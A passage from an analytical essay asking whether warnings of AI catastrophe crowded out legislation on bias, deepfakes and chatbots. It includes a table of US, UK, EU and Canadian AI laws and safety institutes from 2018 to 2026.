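Both starting years have problems. Starting in 2022 includes the arrival of ChatGPT, which would have increased attention to every kind of risk without any letters. Starting in 2023 leaves out the first effects of the letters, and 2023 was an exceptional year. The comparison still suggests that crowding out was more likely by 2025, when total attention had stopped growing, than in early 2023, when it was growing so fast that a new subject didn't have to replace an old one.

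The starting date also affects comparisons of Congress's posts about AI. Ethics became much more common in those posts between 2017 and 2019, so a comparison that starts in 2017 would show an increase, while one that starts at the end of 2019 could easily show a decline.

### What legislators and governments actually produced

The table lists the main laws and public bodies on AI risk from the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada, along with some American measures on competitiveness. It leaves out executive orders, voluntary promises and failed bills. "No" means that none of the best-known warnings included a request for the measure.

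| Measure or body | Year | Main concern | Did prominent technologists ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's resolution on the Asilomar principles | 2018 | Catastrophe, among others | Yes |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Catastrophe | Partly |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Catastrophe | Partly |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | 2024 | Catastrophe | Partly |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Catastrophe | Unclear; Bengio asked for a law |
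| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophe | Yes, but some wanted more |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | Catastrophe | Yes, but some wanted more |
| Connecticut's protection for AI whistleblowers | 2026 | Catastrophe | Yes |
| City bans on official use of facial recognition | 2019–2020 | Bias and privacy | Partly |
| Federal advisory subcommittee on AI in policing | 2021 | Bias | No; Buolamwini wanted a moratorium |
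| Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms | 2021 | Bias | No |
| Colorado's limits on facial recognition | 2022 | Bias and privacy | No |
| Colorado's law on high-risk AI | 2024, narrowed in 2026 | Bias | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | 2024 | Bias and other harms | Not clearly |
| Texas's ban on discriminatory uses of AI | 2025 | Bias | No |
| National Academies study of AI and work | 2021 | Jobs | Unclear; Brynjolfsson co-chaired it |
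| Tennessee's law on copying musicians' voices | 2024 | Fakes | No |
| California's watermarking law | 2024 | Fakes | Yes |
| Federal Take It Down Act | 2025 | Sexual deepfakes | No |
| Utah's rules for mental health chatbots | 2025 | Users' safety and privacy | No |
| Chatbot laws in California and New York | 2025 | Children and self-harm | No |
| Similar chatbot laws in 14 states | 2026 | Children and self-harm | No |
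| National Security Commission on AI | 2018 | Competition and security | No; Stefanik proposed it |
| 19 of the commission's recommendations | 2021 | Competition and security | Yes |
| National AI Initiative | 2021 | Competition and research | Partly |

A city ban and a European regulation each take up one row, so the number of rows is a poor measure of how much legislators did. The last column is more useful, and shows that technologists had asked for most of the measures on catastrophe, at least in part, but for very few of those on deepfakes or chatbots.

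Yet legislators were most active on deepfakes and chatbots. A study of state legislation, described in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Tech Policy Press), found almost 500 bills on generative AI, many of them about election deepfakes or explicit images. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them. According to Stanford HAI, a widely reported teenage suicide linked to an AI companion led lawmakers to examine such products more closely in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of that year. Legislators from both parties wanted to protect children and could point to specific victims.

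Warnings of extinction from the most famous people in AI did not prevent legislators from regulating present harms. In California, SB 53 was one of 20 AI laws enacted in 2025. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44% of state committee reports on AI discussed misinformation, and that the reports gave less attention to unlikely but severe dangers than researchers in human–computer interaction did.

It is harder to judge whether warnings of catastrophe crowded out bias. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms in 2026, chiefly because of what happened in Colorado. Illinois legislators, meanwhile, passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier models. A critic could say that legislators were doing more about catastrophe just as they were doing less about bias.

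But different states did these things, and Colorado's legislators had more direct reasons for retreating, such as business opposition and xAI's lawsuit. Federal pressure may also have mattered. Brennen notes that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made exceptions for child safety and data centres, and states legislated heavily on both. The order made no similar exception for discrimination. Some narrower protections still passed, including at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Members of Congress also continued to write bills, including one from January 2026 that would set up civil rights offices in federal agencies to reduce AI bias, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

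The only item on jobs in the table is a study that Congress ordered two years before the pause letter. There was no earlier series of laws on AI and unemployment that the warnings could have interrupted.

### Bodies with a fixed staff

The critics have a stronger case about public bodies, which have limited budgets and staff. British ministers ruled out work on bias for their AI institute but kept its work on weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice likewise requires companies always to consider loss of control, but not large-scale discrimination.

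In both cases, somebody had to choose between risks and gave priority to catastrophic ones. Bengio had a role in both projects, so prominent technologists were close to the decisions, but that doesn't prove they caused them. The AI Act already covered bias elsewhere, and British ministers were trying to stay close to the Trump administration. These facts could also explain the choices.
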